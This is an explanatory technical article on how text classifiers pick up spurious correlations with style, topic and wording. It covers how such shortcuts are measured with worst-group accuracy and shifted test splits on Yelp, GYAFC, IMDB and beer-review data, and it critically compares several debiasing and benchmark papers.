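# Removing spurious style and sentiment correlations from text-classifier embeddings, and testing the result on review data

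## Text classifiers, embeddings and spurious correlations

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then train the classifier on examples with the correct labels, and it learns which properties of a text go with which label. Some of those properties go with the label only by accident, and this kind of link is called a spurious correlation. For example, if the positive reviews in the training data happen to be the formally written ones, a classifier can do well on that data by detecting formality, but it will misjudge formally written complaints.

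### From a text to a label

The pretrained model inside such a classifier is the encoder. It takes a text and returns a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every text. It first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own vector. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector based on the tokens around it, so "cold" gets different numbers in "cold soup" and "cold beer". RoBERTa-large, the encoder that Uddin, Farazi and colleagues used in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. A last step, pooling, reduces the token vectors to one, either by keeping only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text or by averaging over all tokens. The resulting vector, which has 1,024 numbers for RoBERTa-large, is the embedding of the text.

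Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings, but this similarity combines topic, sentiment, register, dialect and an author's mannerisms, and no coordinate represents only the property a developer cares about. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) builds on earlier findings that ordinary training produces good internal representations of both the features that determine the label and those that merely accompany it.

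The classification head sits on top of the encoder and turns the embedding into a label. With two labels, it is often a single linear layer, with one weight for each coordinate of the embedding plus a constant. The head multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results and the constant to get a score s = w·h + b, where h is the embedding, w the weights and b the constant. It then converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the review is positive. A score of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88.

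Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the w and b that give the lowest average loss over the training data. Each labelled review contributes a loss of −log p if it is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. At p = 0.88, the loss is about 0.13 for a positive review and about 2.1 for a negative one, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. ERM does not distinguish between a coordinate that tracks sentiment and one that tracks formality. If both correlate with the label, using either lowers the loss, so training gives weight to both.

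### Why developers freeze the encoder

A developer can train only the head and leave the encoder's weights unchanged (a frozen encoder), or train the encoder too (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning needs a training job, a learning-rate search, and a separate copy of the weights, or at least an add-on, for every task. On small datasets, as Uddin and colleagues note, it can also produce a classifier that gives every input the same label. A frozen encoder avoids these problems. One copy can serve many heads, and a company can compute its archive's embeddings once and reuse them for each new question.

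Freezing the encoder lowers accuracy, at least with a simple classifier head. Across eleven datasets with 512 labelled training examples each, Uddin and colleagues got 87.2% accuracy with a linear head on the last layer of frozen RoBERTa-large and 93.2% with full fine-tuning. With up to 8,192 examples, the gap shrank from six points to just over three. Much of the gap seems to come from relying on a single linear layer applied to a single embedding. Their own method also keeps the encoder frozen but uses many prompts and layers, and it slightly outscored fine-tuning on those eleven datasets. On six other datasets that were not used to design the method, it stayed within about half a point of fine-tuning on average. However, it has to run the encoder 17 times per text, which offsets part of the saving from freezing the encoder.

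One could ask a large language model for the label instead of using an encoder. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, priced both options in January 2026. Fine-tuned encoders cost between 5 and 33 dollars per million texts, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost between 192 and 2,702 dollars. The language models did slightly better on film reviews and worse on news topics. Newer models have since replaced these two language models, and the cost ratio may have narrowed. Still, a small encoder remains an obvious choice for assigning a fixed list of labels to millions of texts.

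### Shortcuts, groups and tests

A spurious attribute is a property of the text that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on such an attribute. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the example of beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and give lower ratings, while casual drinkers write casually and give higher ones. A classifier trained on these reviews may mark a formal review as negative even if it praises the beer. The spurious attribute can also be the presence of a particular word or topic.

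A small invented dataset makes the arithmetic visible. Here formality goes with praise, the opposite of the beer example; the direction makes no difference.

| | Formal | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Negative reviews | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Each of the four inner cells is a group, meaning all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Consider a rule that ignores the reviewer's opinion of the food and labels every formal review positive and every informal review negative. It is right about the 450 formal positive reviews and the 450 informal negative ones and wrong about the other 100, so its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 90%. If style and sentiment were unrelated, with 250 reviews in every cell, the same rule would score 50%, the same as random guessing. If the correlation were reversed, with 450 informal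 positive reviews and 450 formal negative ones, it would score 10%.

An in-distribution test uses data with the same correlation as the training data. In a shifted test, which many papers call "out-of-distribution", the correlation is absent or reversed. Zhou and colleagues call the reversed kind an anti-test. The usual practice of setting aside a random tenth of the data for testing always produces an in-distribution test, which cannot expose the shortcut because the shortcut also works on the test data.

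Trained classifiers rarely follow a pure rule like this one. They mix evidence from content and style. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the reviews where style agrees with sentiment in the expected way and on 60% of those where the two conflict. Its accuracy on any test is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each kind of review is:

- in-distribution: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%
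- style and sentiment unrelated: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%
- link reversed: 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.8%

The three lines use the same classifier and differ only in the mix of reviews. This is also why a classifier that ignores style can lose a little accuracy on the in-distribution test but gain a lot on other mixes.

### Measuring the damage

A second weakness of accuracy is that a rare label hardly affects it, so many papers also report F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts with that label that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 averages the F1 of all labels with equal weight. A classifier that never predicts a rare label gets an F1 of zero for it. But a classifier can still get a high F1 by using a shortcut,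 as it can with accuracy. In the 1,000-review example, the formality rule's macro F1 is the same as its accuracy on every test, at 0.9 on the in-distribution test, 0.5 on the unrelated one and 0.1 on the reversed one.

Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy within any single group. The formality rule misclassifies every formal negative review and every informal positive one, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 on all three tests, including the one where its overall accuracy is 90%. The mixed classifier's worst-group accuracy would be 60%.

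Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious attribute and recording it for every test example. The worst group is also often small, which makes the estimate noisy. With 50 reviews in a group, an observed accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

CivilComments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, shows the same pattern at scale. Its attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or a race. Zhou and Zhu list the sizes of the four training groups:

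| | No identity mentioned | Identity mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 148,486 | 90,337 |
| Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |

About 8% of the comments without an identity term are toxic, compared with 16% of those with one. This link is much weaker than the one in the invented reviews, but a standard classifier built on the encoder BERT still reached only 57.4% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 92.6% on average. Zhou and Zhu take these accuracy figures from an earlier study by Shikai Qiu and colleagues. A program that always answered "harmless" would be correct on 88.7% of the training comments, so the 92.6% average is less impressive than it looks.

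### Two meanings of "style"

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. The field treats both sentiment and formality as styles. Standard exercises include turning negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and turning casual sentences into formal ones with GYAFC, a corpus of informal sentences and their formal counterparts. Researchers train classifiers with style as the label to check whether the rewriting worked.

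In debiasing research, "style" usually means the attribute that the classifier should ignore. Zhou and colleagues use the word for register (formal or casual) and for an author's manner (Shakespeare or Hemingway), while the rating or emotion is the label. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. Removing formality from a set of embeddings may improve a sentiment classifier, but a formality classifier that uses the same embeddings would stop working.

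### Toxicity filters

These errors also affect which posts moderation systems remove. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed heavily to harmless text being flagged. The likely source is a correlation in the data. In one hate speech dataset used in the audit, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate. Dialect can also lead to harmless text being flagged. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless image prompts in five English dialects, then ran them through an open-source filter built on a small encoder. The filter flagged 15.6% of the prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Random misspellings that shifted the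 embedding equally far did not explain the difference. However, the same filter flagged only 8% of the Jamaican English prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error, missing more of the harmful prompts in Jamaican and African American English. Platforms are now moving from such filters to large language models, but this may not solve the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some of them reclaimed by the groups they once insulted. None of the systems agreed reliably with members of those communities, though the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old.

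### Where one can intervene

A developer who knows about a spurious correlation can attack it in the training data, in the embedding or in the final classifier.

The most direct way to remove a spurious correlation is to change the training data. In the 1,000-review example, keeping 50 reviews from each group removes the correlation completely but discards 800 reviews. Counting each of the 100 rare reviews nine times also balances the groups, without discarding any. Kim and colleagues report that group-balanced training removed the dialect penalty from their filter, and they attribute most of the gain to the balancing rather than to a special training objective. Their method requires knowing the dialect of every training text. Writing new examples can also break the correlation, but it is expensive.

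Retraining only the final classifier, or head, takes little compute. The developer leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains the head, either with more weight on the examples that the first version got wrong or on a small dataset in which the correlation does not hold. The rationale is the finding that the embedding already contains the features that matter, so the head only has to use the right ones. But this fixes only that head, and another head trained on the same embeddings can learn the same shortcut.

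Changing the embedding could fix the problem once for every head trained on it later. If the encoder is frozen, this means inserting a debiasing module, which is a formula or small network, between the encoder and the head. If the encoder can be trained, it means changing the training so that the encoder produces different embeddings. Either approach risks removing information the task needs. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to earlier projection methods, because removing everything along an attribute's direction can damage useful meaning when the attribute and the label partly overlap. What follows is mainly about changing the embedding, which has to work better than retraining the head to be worthwhile, since retraining the head takes less work.

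## Yelp, GYAFC and the biased and balanced splits made from them

Researchers can build a shifted test by creating new texts, for instance by having a language model rewrite reviews in another style, or by dividing an existing dataset so that the correlation holds in one part and not in the other. Two papers with overlapping authors use the second method. *SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) describes a debiasing module that breaks up clusters of similar texts with the same label, and *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that discards information about a text's topic. Both papers use Yelp reviews. *SCISSOR* also uses GYAFC, and *CURE* also uses film reviews from IMDB.

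### Yelp: whole reviews and single sentences

Yelp customers rate businesses from one to five stars and write a review. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built two datasets from 1,569,264 reviews that Yelp had released for a research competition. One uses the exact star rating as the label and has 130,000 training and 10,000 test reviews for each of the five ratings. The other, Yelp polarity, has only two labels, positive and negative, with 280,000 training and 19,000 test reviews for each. Because the labels come from the customers' star ratings, a two-star review that praises the food but complains about the bill is labeled negative as a whole.

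It is not entirely clear which star ratings count as positive. Zhang and colleagues write that they treated 1 and 2 stars as negative and 3 and 4 as positive, which leaves the five-star reviews unexplained. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) takes this literally and describes the five-star reviews as dropped. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier* (2021) instead gives 4 and 5 stars as the positive label, which excludes three-star reviews.

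Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) created the other Yelp dataset for research on text style transfer, in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*. They labeled reviews above three stars positive and those below three negative, and left out three-star reviews. Because they needed short sentences, they discarded reviews of more than ten sentences, split the rest into sentences, and dropped any sentence of more than 15 words. They gave each remaining sentence the label of its whole review. This produced about 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences.

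*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) released a processed version of the sentence data, to which crowdworkers had added an opposite-sentiment rewrite of every test sentence. *Style Transformer* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reused that release, and SCISSOR and CURE both cite *Style Transformer* for their Yelp data. The dataset has 443,259 training sentences (266,041 positive and 177,218 negative), plus 2,000 of each sentiment for development and 500 of each for testing. The sentences are all in lower case and average 8.9 words. A typical positive one is "everything is fresh and so delicious !" and a typical negative one is "the food 's ok , the service is among the worst i have encountered ."

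Copying a review's label to each of its sentences makes some labels wrong. Shen and colleagues call the practice "clearly an oversimplification", since some sentences only give background. Of the 500 test sentences drawn for their human evaluation, judges found 37 neutral (7.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). A kind sentence in a one-star review also keeps the negative label, so there may be further errors. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) went back to whole reviews partly because their labels are more reliable.

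Because of this noise, a classifier that read every opinion correctly and answered "positive" for the neutral sentences would score about 97%. Shen and colleagues' classifier, a small convolutional network called TextCNN, already reached 97.4%, so an ordinary test can show almost no improvement. Neutral sentences may also encourage shortcuts, because a sentence like "we went there for lunch on a friday" contains no opinion and training can only link its label to the topic or the wording.

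### GYAFC: formality as the label

*Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018) presents Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), which has about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences, including separately collected development and test sentences. Rao and Tetreault took sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum, and removed questions, sentences with web links, and sentences shorter than five or longer than 25 words. They scored the remaining 40 million sentences for formality with a classifier trained on about 5,000 human ratings. They then sampled 53,000 informal sentences from each of the two subject areas with the most informal sentences, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite each one formally. Four experts reviewed the work and rejected poor rewrites.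 One pair matches "Gotta see both sides of the story." with "You have to consider both sides of the story."

GYAFC has formality labels but no sentiment labels. A good result on it therefore shows that a formality classifier avoids other cues, such as topic, but not that a method removes formality from a sentiment classifier's embeddings.

The way the corpus came about also gives a classifier cues that have little to do with choosing formal words. Forum users typed every informal sentence in the training set, and paid crowdworkers wrote every formal one, so the label coincides with the kind of author. Rao and Tetreault examined 50 rewrites to see what the workers had changed:

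| Type of change | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased a phrase | 47% |
| Corrected capitals | 46% |
| Changed punctuation | 40% |
| Expanded contractions | 12% |
| Normalised spelling and similar | 10% |

Capitals and full stops are legitimate signs of formal writing, but a classifier that depends on them will label a carelessly typed legal letter informal. Length is a weaker cue, since informal sentences in the Entertainment & Music training data average 11.9 words and their formal versions 12.6.

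The labels are also less clear-cut than their names suggest. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), an automatic scorer gave the informal sentences in that area an average of −1.06 and the formal ones 0.12, which is roughly neutral. "Formal" in GYAFC therefore often means tidied up. The classifier that selected the informal sentences had a correlation of only 0.38 with human judgements in these two areas, so some of these sentences were probably not very informal originally.

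Even so, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) calls GYAFC a standard benchmark. It remains useful partly because each informal sentence is paired with a formal one about the same thing, so in the full training set, knowing a sentence's topic barely helps predict its label.

### IMDB: long film reviews

The IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, each labelled positive or negative. Andrew Maas and colleagues published it in 2011 and took the labels from the reviewers' scores. Dai and colleagues describe the reviews as highly polar, so there are no middling verdicts. One reviewer compares the time-travel film *Time Chasers* to *Back to the Future* and says it "fails to hit the mark". An IMDB review usually covers several aspects of a film, such as plot, acting and music, so it is harder to assign a single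 topic to than a nine-word Yelp sentence.

Dai and colleagues also made a sentence-level version of this dataset. They split the reviews into sentences and kept only those that a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, which left about 366,000 for training. This removes many neutral sentences, but it also selects sentences that are easy for a classifier, including any that are easy because of a shortcut.

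### The cluster split

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier can learn a shortcut from a whole region of the embedding space as well as from single words. They give the example of a shop whose food reviews are all positive. A classifier trained on them may judge a complaint about ice cream to be positive, even if it has never seen the words "ice cream", because the embedding lies close to those of other food reviews. No existing test covered this kind of shortcut, so they made one from the data:

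1. The encoder turns every text into an embedding.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales these numbers into probabilities of moving from one text to another in a random walk.
3. The program squares the matrix of probabilities, which gives the probabilities after two steps of the walk. It then raises each entry to a power and rescales again, which strengthens the strong links. With a power of 2, for example, links of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
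4. After enough repetitions, the matrix falls apart into blocks with no links between them. Each block is a cluster. The procedure is called Markov clustering.
5. Clusters in which one label dominates go into the training part, and clusters with a balanced mix of labels go into the test part.
6. Random removal of texts makes the two parts equally large and gives each the same number of texts per label overall.

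A text's cluster helps predict its label in the training split but not in the test split. The training labels are still balanced overall. Classifiers trained on the skewed clusters did worse on the balanced ones, and the largest drop among the text datasets was about 20 points, for BERT on GYAFC. Training BERT on balanced clusters instead shrank the gap to about 3 points.

The result is consistent with a shortcut, but the split changes more than the correlation. Because it keeps each cluster whole, the test part never contains the negative ice-cream review from the middle of the positive food cluster. Its texts come from other regions, and the classifier may misclassify them simply because it was trained on few similar texts. Training on balanced clusters is a partial check on this, since unfamiliar texts should cause errors in both directions.

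A second explanation is also consistent with that check. An encoder's embeddings already reflect sentiment to some degree, so texts with a clear opinion will tend to form clusters with one dominant label, while neutral and mislabeled sentences are more likely to end up in mixed clusters. The balanced part would then be harder for any classifier, whether or not it relies on a shortcut, and a classifier trained on it would lose little accuracy on the easier skewed part. A more direct test would measure accuracy on the minority-label texts within the skewed clusters, which is worst-group accuracy with the cluster as the attribute.

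The evaluation is also circular. Yang and colleagues use Markov clusters to define the shift, and their method uses the same kind of clusters to decide which texts to push apart. The method therefore starts with nearly exact knowledge of the spurious attribute in the test. The rival methods do not have this advantage; one, for example, has a language model rewrite suspicious wording in the training data. As a partial check, the team replaced Markov clustering inside their method with k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Accuracy on the two text datasets fell by about two points at most. But k-means still groups texts by their embeddings, so this result does not show that the method would work against a shortcut defined in another way.

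It is also unclear what the clusters represent. Yang and colleagues compared them with the groupings of a separate topic model, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. They report 1.93 for BERT and 2.44 for RoBERTa on Yelp. Since the index cannot exceed 1, these figures are presumably multiplied by 100, as the team did in some of its other tables. The real values would then be about 0.02, barely better than chance, although the team sees a clear link between clusters and topics. Shared vocabulary explains more. They measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both:

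| Encoder | Yelp, same cluster | Yelp, different clusters | GYAFC, same cluster | GYAFC, different clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.4% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| RoBERTa | 11.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The clusters from Llama 3.2, a newer and larger language model, have almost no relation to shared words and even less to topics. Without debiasing, Llama scored 95.0% on the balanced Yelp clusters, far above the older encoders BERT (81.2%) and RoBERTa (75.8%). Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on shortcuts. This may be right, but if Llama's clusters are close to arbitrary, the split created less of a shift for it, and its high score would partly reflect an easier test.

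GYAFC's pairing of formal and informal versions of the same sentence adds a complication. If an encoder placed the two versions close together, each cluster would be about half formal and half informal. Skewed clusters can only arise where the embeddings separate the two versions, either by formality itself or by something that goes with it, such as punctuation. Breaking up skewed clusters could therefore remove part of what the classifier is supposed to detect.

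### The topic split

Kocak and colleagues define the spurious attribute in words, as the topic of a text. Their procedure does not depend on an encoder:

1. GPT-4o reads each text and names its main topic in one word. The instructions suggest "acting", "plot" and "cinematography" for films, and label the *Time Chasers* review "plot".
2. GPT-4o receives the list of all these words, proposes a smaller set of topics, and assigns each word to the closest one.
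3. A program calculates how much each topic reveals about the label.
4. The k topics that reveal the most supply the training data and an in-distribution test. The k topics that reveal the least supply the shifted test.

Step 3 uses mutual information, a measure of how far two things depart from being independent. For a topic c and the set of labels Y, the score is

I(c; Y) = Σ P(c, y) · log [ P(c, y) / (P(c) · P(y)) ],

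where the sum runs over the labels y. P(c, y) is the share of all texts that have both topic c and label y, while P(c) and P(y) are the shares with that topic and with that label. If topic and label are independent, P(c, y) equals P(c) · P(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the score.

Suppose 1,000 invented reviews, half of them positive, fall into four topics. The scores use natural logarithms:

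| Topic | Positive | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 160 | 40 | 0.039 |
| Waiting times | 40 | 160 | 0.039 |
| Decor | 20 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Service | 280 | 300 | 0.0003 |

For food, P(c, positive) is 0.16, P(c, negative) is 0.04, and P(c) · P(y) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for either label. The score is 0.16 × log 1.6 + 0.04 × log 0.4 = 0.075 − 0.037, or about 0.039 if the two terms are not rounded first. With k = 2, the classifier trains on food and waiting times, which have 200 positive and 200 negative reviews in total. The rule "food is positive, waiting times are negative" is right for 320 of these 400 reviews.

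The score can also understate the imbalance of a rare topic. Every decor review in the example is positive, but decor ranks well below food because it is rare. With k = 2, it would join service in the supposedly balanced test group. Kocak and colleagues describe their test group as having equal numbers of positive and negative texts for each topic. In the example, that condition would exclude decor and leave 280 positive and 280 negative service reviews.

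The topic split improves on the cluster split because a person can read the topics and disagree with them, and because every encoder can be tested on the same split. It is also less circular, but CURE still trains its networks with the same GPT-4o topics that define the test. The test topics also differ from the training topics, so a drop in accuracy can again come from unfamiliar subject matter as well as from a shortcut.

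The results depend on GPT-4o's labels, so the team checked them in a small human study. Seven people rated ten labels from each dataset on a scale from 1, "not accurately at all", to 5, "extremely accurately". The average was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB. All the Yelp ratings were above 3, compared with 70% of the IMDB ratings. With so small a sample, up to about a quarter of the labels in the full Yelp dataset could still be wrong even if all ten were right. The raters also judged only whether a label suited its text, so their ratings are little evidence that the topics are independent of sentiment. Kocak and colleagues note that most IMDB reviews labelled "humor" are positive, and regard that link as natural. Calling a film funny is often praise, so a classifier that ignored humour would lose useful evidence of sentiment.

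### Why "Yelp accuracy" differs between papers

The figures below are all accuracies on "Yelp" without any debiasing:

| Source | Classifier | Texts | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | counts of word sequences | whole reviews | in-distribution | 95.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | TextCNN | sentences | in-distribution | 97.4% |
| Kocak and colleagues | RoBERTa | sentences | in-distribution, topic split | 93.8% |
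| Kocak and colleagues | RoBERTa | sentences | shifted, topic split | 89.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | RoBERTa | sentences | shifted, cluster split | 75.8% |

The last two rows have the same encoder and cite the same version of the data, but their scores differ by 13.5 points. The split is the most obvious reason, though the amount of training data may also contribute. On the in-distribution test, RoBERTa scores below the much simpler TextCNN, probably because the topic split leaves it with only part of the training sentences.

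In the cluster split, each encoder produces its own clusters, so BERT and RoBERTa were probably not tested on the same sentences. The apparent strength of larger models does not carry over to the other split. Kocak and colleagues also tried a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached only 70.7% on IMDB without debiasing, while the much smaller RoBERTa reached 78.8% on the shifted test.

Papers use the name "Yelp" for different datasets. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018) lists 444,101 training and 126,670 test sentences for Yelp, while *Exploring Contextual Word-level Style Relevance for Unsupervised Style Transfer* (2020) lists about 448,000 and 1,000. *Prompt-Based Editing for Text Style Transfer* (2023) credits the short test sentences to Zhang and colleagues, who published whole reviews. The CURE paper says it used Dai and colleagues'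 version, which has single sentences and two labels, but describes the data as reviews with ratings from 0 to 4.

GYAFC scores have the same problem. *SE-DAE* (Li, Feng and Ou, 2021) and *Transductive Learning for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Xiao, Pang and colleagues, 2021) both use only the Family & Relationships half. *SE-DAE* tests on 500 formal and 500 informal sentences, and *Transductive Learning* tests on 1,019 formal and 1,332 informal ones. Li, Feng and Ou's TextCNN classifier scored 90% on GYAFC, while RoBERTa scored 73.7% on Yang and colleagues' balanced clusters.

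The safest comparison is therefore between the same encoder with and without debiasing, on the same split and in the same paper. Even then, small differences call for caution. Kocak and colleagues' Yelp accuracies are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 400 sentences. At that size, an accuracy of 89% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and a two-point gain means eight more sentences classified correctly.

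## How strongly classifiers rely on style and words planted in reviews

Splitting an existing dataset by cluster or topic changes the subject matter of the test texts as well as the correlation. Planting the correlation mostly avoids this problem. A researcher adds an irrelevant property to ordinary reviews with a certain label, then tests the classifier on similar reviews in which the property is missing or appears with the opposite label.

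Early experiments planted single words in reviews. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, added "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random to positive reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp, until the words had a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on word counts alone. It ranked the four planted words among the most informative, and it predicted well only when the test reviews contained them too. Classifiers can also give large weights to spurious words that nobody planted. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a film-review classifier that gave large positive weights to "spielberg" and "animated", as well as to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece".

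### Seven planted shortcuts

A pretrained encoder has much more to go on than word counts, and real shortcuts are often subtler than a stray "also". The 2024 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues therefore plants seven kinds of shortcut, in three classes:

| Class | Shortcut | Goes with high ratings | Goes with low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | "honestly" | no "honestly" |
| Occurrence | Synonyms | one of 15 phrases such as "to be honest" | none of them |
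| Occurrence | Category | a sentence naming a country | a sentence naming a city |
| Style | Register | formal wording | casual wording |
| Style | Author | Shakespeare | Hemingway |
| Concept | Occurrence | a comment on a beer's aroma | a comment on its appearance |
| Concept | Correlation | praise for the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

The first five use Yelp reviews rated one to five stars and Go Emotions, a set of short texts from which the team kept four labels (neutral, amusement, joy and excitement). The two concept shortcuts use beer reviews, where the classifier predicts the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The team attached a comment about aroma or appearance to each palate review.

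To plant the word "honestly", the team deleted every existing instance and then inserted the word at the start of a randomly chosen sentence. For the category shortcut, they put a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" at the start of the review. The test reviews name countries and cities that never occur in training, so memorising names does not help.

To create the style shortcuts, the language model Llama2-70b rewrote the reviews using four prompts: one for complex sentences and professional language, one for short sentences and spoken words, one for Shakespeare's style, and one for Hemingway's. The Shakespeare version of a short note praising a beer's balance begins "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance". Because rewriting is slow, the style experiments use 4,500 training and 5,000 test reviews, about half as many as the word experiments.

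The rating determines how likely a review is to get the planted property. For register, the chance of a formal rewrite is 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five, and all other reviews become casual. A setting called λ multiplies these chances in the training data, so at λ = 0.6, 60% of the five-star training reviews are formal. The normal test always uses λ = 1. The anti-test reverses the chances, so every one-star review is formal and every five-star review is casual.

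These numbers make the test severe. A classifier that used only register, answering "five stars" for formal reviews and "one star" for casual ones, would score 40% on the normal test and 0% on the anti-test. Random guessing would score 20% on both. With λ = 1, the training data contain no casual five-star reviews and no formal one-star reviews, so no training example contradicts the rule that casual reviews never get five stars. These two missing kinds of review make up 40% of the anti-test.

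### What BERT lost

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT, rather than freezing it and training a head, and averaged five runs. The accuracies on five-star Yelp are:

| Planted shortcut | Normal test | Anti-test | Drop, λ = 1 | Drop, λ = 0.8 | Drop, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 27.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Synonyms | 63.5% | 44.8% | 18.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 26.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
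| Register | 60.8% | 41.5% | 19.3 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Author | 60.4% | 33.3% | 27.1 | 11.6 | 7.2 |

A normal score of 60% to 65% is reasonable for this task, since people would often disagree about whether a review deserves three stars or four. Uddin and colleagues scored 60% to 67%, depending on the training method, when predicting Yelp ratings from one to five stars with a newer encoder and 8,192 labelled reviews.

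The country-or-city result is probably the most informative about embeddings. BERT lost 27 points even though the test names never appeared in its training data, so it must have learned something like "countries are good, cities are bad". Deleting a list of known trigger words would not remove this kind of shortcut.

Real correlations are rarely perfect, so the last two columns matter most in practice, and the headline figures at λ = 1 exaggerate what a developer would usually see. At λ = 0.8, a fifth of the five-star training reviews (about 180) are casual. Together with the smaller changes at the other ratings, this halved the drop for register. The drop for "honestly" shrank by more than two thirds. Author style was the most persistent shortcut, with a drop of seven points at λ = 0.6.

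A reversed correlation is also rarer in practice than one that disappears. The classifier trained at λ = 1 scored 54.0% on unmodified reviews, which don't contain the word "honestly". That is nine points below its normal score but well above the 36.4% it scored on the anti-test.

Accuracy also fell on the other datasets, though by different amounts. On Go Emotions, BERT's accuracy fell by 41 to 71 points, including a fall from 89.1% to 30.2% when the planted cue was register. The dataset has only 1,619 training texts, and one emotion seems to be much more common than the others, so a shortcut that makes BERT wrong about that emotion lowers accuracy a lot. On the beer reviews, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.4% when the planted cue was whether the text mentioned aroma or appearance, and from 91.2% to 69.5% when it was the opinion of the aroma.

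### Did the rewrites keep their meaning?

The style results depend on Llama2-70b having changed only the style. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the rewritten Yelp reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 stands for "75% similar" on the first two questions and for "a little" added or omitted on the last two:

| Question | Formal | Shakespeare | Hemingway |
|---|---|---|---|
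| Same meaning | 4.00 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| Same attitude | 4.10 | 4.12 | 5.00 |
| Nothing added | 4.16 | 4.32 | 5.00 |
| Nothing omitted | 4.84 | 4.69 | 4.00 |

The team regards these as very high scores and the data as faithful. That seems generous for the second row, because attitude determines the rating, and an average near 4 leaves room for a four-star review to turn into a three-star one. The team concedes that labels may have shifted for middling reviews and that the length limit cut some rewrites short. The exact averages of 5.00 and 4.00 are also odd for thousands of texts. GPT-4 probably gave nearly every review the same mark, which would mean it was not judging them closely. The casual rewrites have no scores.

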